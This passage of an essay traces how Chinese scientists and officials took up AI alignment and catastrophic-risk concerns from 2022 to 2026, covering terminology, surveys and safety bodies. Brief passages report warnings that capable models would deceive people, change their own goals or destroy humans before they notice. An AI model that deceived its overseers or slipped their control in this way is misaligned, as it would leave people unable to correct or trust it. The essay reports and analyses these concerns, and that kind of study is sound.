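Most of the earlier authors had used terms other than "alignment". The Yudkowsky translation has "Friendly AI", the Peking University group borrowed "value loading" from Bostrom, and Zeng wrote about harmonious coexistence. A few specialists in China already knew the word before ChatGPT, though probably not many other people had noticed it. Zhu's robot paper of July 2022 has "value alignment" in its English title, and by then Concordia AI had begun to hold lectures on alignment and translate English texts about it. Its speakers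 included Tegmark and Krueger, the two visitors Zhang Ya-Qin hosted the following June.

ChatGPT gave the word "alignment" a practical use. OpenAI had trained the model partly on people's ratings of its answers, a method researchers regard as a form of alignment. Chinese companies that wanted a similar product needed the method, so their engineers had to learn the vocabulary whether or not they worried about superintelligence.

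The word "alignment" then spread quickly. Lecture slides from GAIR, a research group on generative AI, cite a 2023 Chinese edition of Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*. The lecturer asks whether people are aligning machines or machines are aligning people. China's main standards body for AI mentioned alignment in a 2023 document. In October of that year, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-guided association, began a project on "value alignment" (价值对齐) and called the task increasingly urgent. In November, Global Times quoted law professor Yao Jia as saying that developers should pursue value alignment from the start.

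The same newspaper article raises the possibility of an "intelligent mutiny" (智能叛变). It then gives the example of an industrial robot in South Korea that killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of vegetables. This was a recognition failure, so despite the new vocabulary, people still confused an accident with a rebellion.

Some of the ideas behind the new word were older. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese survey from Peking University, lists four aims of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The first three correspond to the three sources of danger in the 2021 paper from the same university. Gao Wen co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the long English survey on which the Chinese one is based. But researchers abroad used similar categories, so Ji and colleagues may not have taken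 theirs from the 2021 paper.

The term "alignment" also introduced an ambiguity, because it doesn't specify whose values the machine should follow. A draft Chinese standard of October 2023 listed 31 kinds of unsafe content, including anything that violates "socialist core values". Companies would ask a model at least 1,000 test questions, and 90 per cent of the answers would have to be acceptable. A model that passed would be aligned with the regulator's wishes about what it says, but the test would not show whether a more capable model would let its makers switch it off.

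### Books, insiders or ChatGPT

There are three plausible explanations for why so many Chinese experts spoke about catastrophic risk in 2023. Their reading may have prepared them, a few individuals and institutes may have kept the subject alive until others were ready to listen, or ChatGPT and foreign colleagues may have persuaded them.

If reading the Chinese texts had prepared people, their statements in 2023 should show traces of them, but few do. The Ditchley signatories' main proposals, such as registering models and fixing a share of research money for safety, don't come from Zhao's essay, Zhou Zhihua's note or the 2021 paper. "Managing AI Risks" had four Chinese authors, but neither Zhao nor Jiang Xiaoyuan was among them. However, a joint statement by scientists from several countries is a poor place to look for Chinese sources, because its authors had to agree on every sentence. Zeng's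 essay is better evidence because he wrote it alone, and it mostly continues his own earlier work.

The records of Zeng and Huang can't settle whether the texts prepared people for the debate either, since a person who publishes a warning is already concerned. The best evidence would come from someone like Yao. An interviewer could ask him whether he had read Zhao or the 2021 paper before ChatGPT and later used their arguments. If he had, the case for the texts' influence would be much stronger.

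Singer and colleagues favour the explanation based on individuals. After interviewing dozens of people and reading hundreds of Chinese documents, they trace Chinese concern about catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In their account, advocates who were well connected to the government and foreign experts later turned that concern into an institution. They think international meetings and statements made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though economic growth still came first.

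This is probably right about Zeng but less clear for the others, because not everyone who built the institution belonged to the early group. Of the four people Singer and colleagues profile, only Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, have a documented record from before 2020. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019. Interviews also have a weakness here, because once a subject has become respectable, people tend to remember having worried about it early.

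The timing suggests that the debate grew because of ChatGPT rather than the work of earlier Chinese researchers. The forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces the summary of a report that Concordia AI published in October 2023. The report describes the experts who worried about advanced AI in 2016 as exceptions. The release of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, led more academics to discuss the risks in 2020, but the two main Chinese AI conferences still held no dedicated sessions on them. The subject became common in 2023. At least 13 notable laboratories also released preprints on AI safety in a single year. Before ChatGPT, a few dozen researchers at most had worked on making advanced AI safe, and they could hardly have trained so many others in that time.

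Interest had already grown after GPT-3, so it was probably driven by the progress of language models in general rather than by ChatGPT alone. A scientist who found strong AI hard to imagine in 2018 could type questions into something like strong AI in 2023, and that might persuade people who had never read Bostrom's book. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, which was then selling a chatbot, warned that year about losing control of advanced AI.

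Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, which mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm. Many of them had published far less about superintelligence than China had, so their signatures can't have depended on a long domestic debate, and China's may not have either. Wu Zhaohui, the Chinese vice minister who spoke at the summit, said that AI must stay under human control. His ministry had already used that wording in 2021, in the norms from Xue's committee. Officials may therefore have drawn more on the committee's norms than on any philosopher or computer scientist.

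Foreign colleagues and Chinese insiders are difficult to separate, because the insiders were often the people who knew the foreigners. Huang had endorsed the Chinese translation of Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on controlling AI. Zhang Hongjiang, who then chaired the Beijing Academy, had discussed it with Russell at a Chinese conference in 2021. Russell therefore had Chinese acquaintances who took his subject seriously well before he met Yao on stage at an event hosted by Huang's academy.

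Letters and invitation lists would help establish who persuaded whom. The small group deserves much of the credit if Huang or Zeng first brought Yao into the discussion, but foreign colleagues deserve more if it was Russell or Bengio. Explaining the speed of the change requires ChatGPT but not the earlier books. The small group does explain why foreign researchers found Chinese hosts and co-signatories within months. Without those contacts, Chinese scientists would probably still have become worried, but later and with less influence abroad.

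### What students at the best universities thought

In an April 2024 survey for the Jamestown Foundation, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University about AI. These students should have been easy for Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zhang Bo, Huang and Gao to reach, since all six worked at one of the two universities. Half of the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, but the students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

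Only 17 per cent of the students surveyed worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 per cent did not, so their professors' signatures had evidently not convinced most of them. Tsinghua students said they knew more about AI than Peking University students did, but fewer of them expected it to overtake people.

American adults also ranked AI last in a similar survey, though they had access to far more English books and news about the danger, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the Chinese writing had failed. A student can take the threat from AI seriously and still think nuclear war more likely. When Corvino and Li asked the students which of AI's risks concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

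The sharp contrast between the students' answers and Zeng's 2021 survey, in which 68 per cent saw an existential risk, doesn't show that concern fell after ChatGPT. Zeng's respondents were judging a machine at or above the human level, whereas the students were saying how worried they were about AI in general. Someone could think strong AI dangerous and not worry because they expect it only after 2100.

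Forty-three per cent of the students opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 35 per cent supported it. In American polls, between 51 and 61 per cent supported a pause. Zeng's centre had asked a Chinese sample a similar question, and 27 per cent wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng and Huang had signed a letter calling for a pause, which most respondents in both Chinese surveys did not support.

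### The same people from 2024 to 2026

Yao became blunter. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, he also signed the statements from that year's meetings in Beijing and Venice. In June 2025 he warned, without mentioning consciousness, that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, which is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

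Zhou Bowen argued that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, and called this the "AI-45° Law" after the diagonal line it makes on a graph. Logogram suspects that Zhou took the idea from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models and had recently published a similar graph. Zhou's laboratory has since become one of the main Chinese centres of AI safety research. Huang's academy has produced much less, although Huang had been thinking about the danger for far longer than Zhou.

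In February 2025 Yao, Xue, Zeng and others gained a formal platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes its launch during an AI summit in Paris, where Xue introduced it and Yao gave a keynote. MIRI dates the association's founding to June, but Singer and colleagues had already seen a document from the February launch. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes.

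The Chinese association only partly resembles Britain's institute, which began with a budget of £50 million a year and employs more than 100 people. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. It joins existing institutes into a network and represents them abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association itself doesn't. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. At its launch it circulated a document calling for early warning of AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

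China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) advises against taking such language as proof that China and the West now worry about the same things. It discusses a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The word's two meanings again make it hard to know what the companies have promised. Yao's remarks about elimination are much clearer, but they commit only Yao.

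Zeng has continued to hope for coexistence while warning about catastrophe. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, the slides for a later talk, he lists what a machine that can evolve by itself might do: exploit people's limitations, change its own goal, or deceive and destroy people before they notice. The same slide reports his group's progress in evolving spiking neural networks. These networks are nowhere near capable of a takeover, but he evidently sees no need to stop researching the ability that worries him.

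By 2026 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were also focusing on more immediate dangers. They met Bengio, Russell and other scientists at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April, for the fifth of the dialogues that began at Ditchley Park. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks within a year. They also asked governments to cooperate against the use of AI to make biological weapons.

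Later that month Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders for a public discussion of the existential threat from AI. Xue said existing international agreements were too fragmented to be as effective as they should be. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep a superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.
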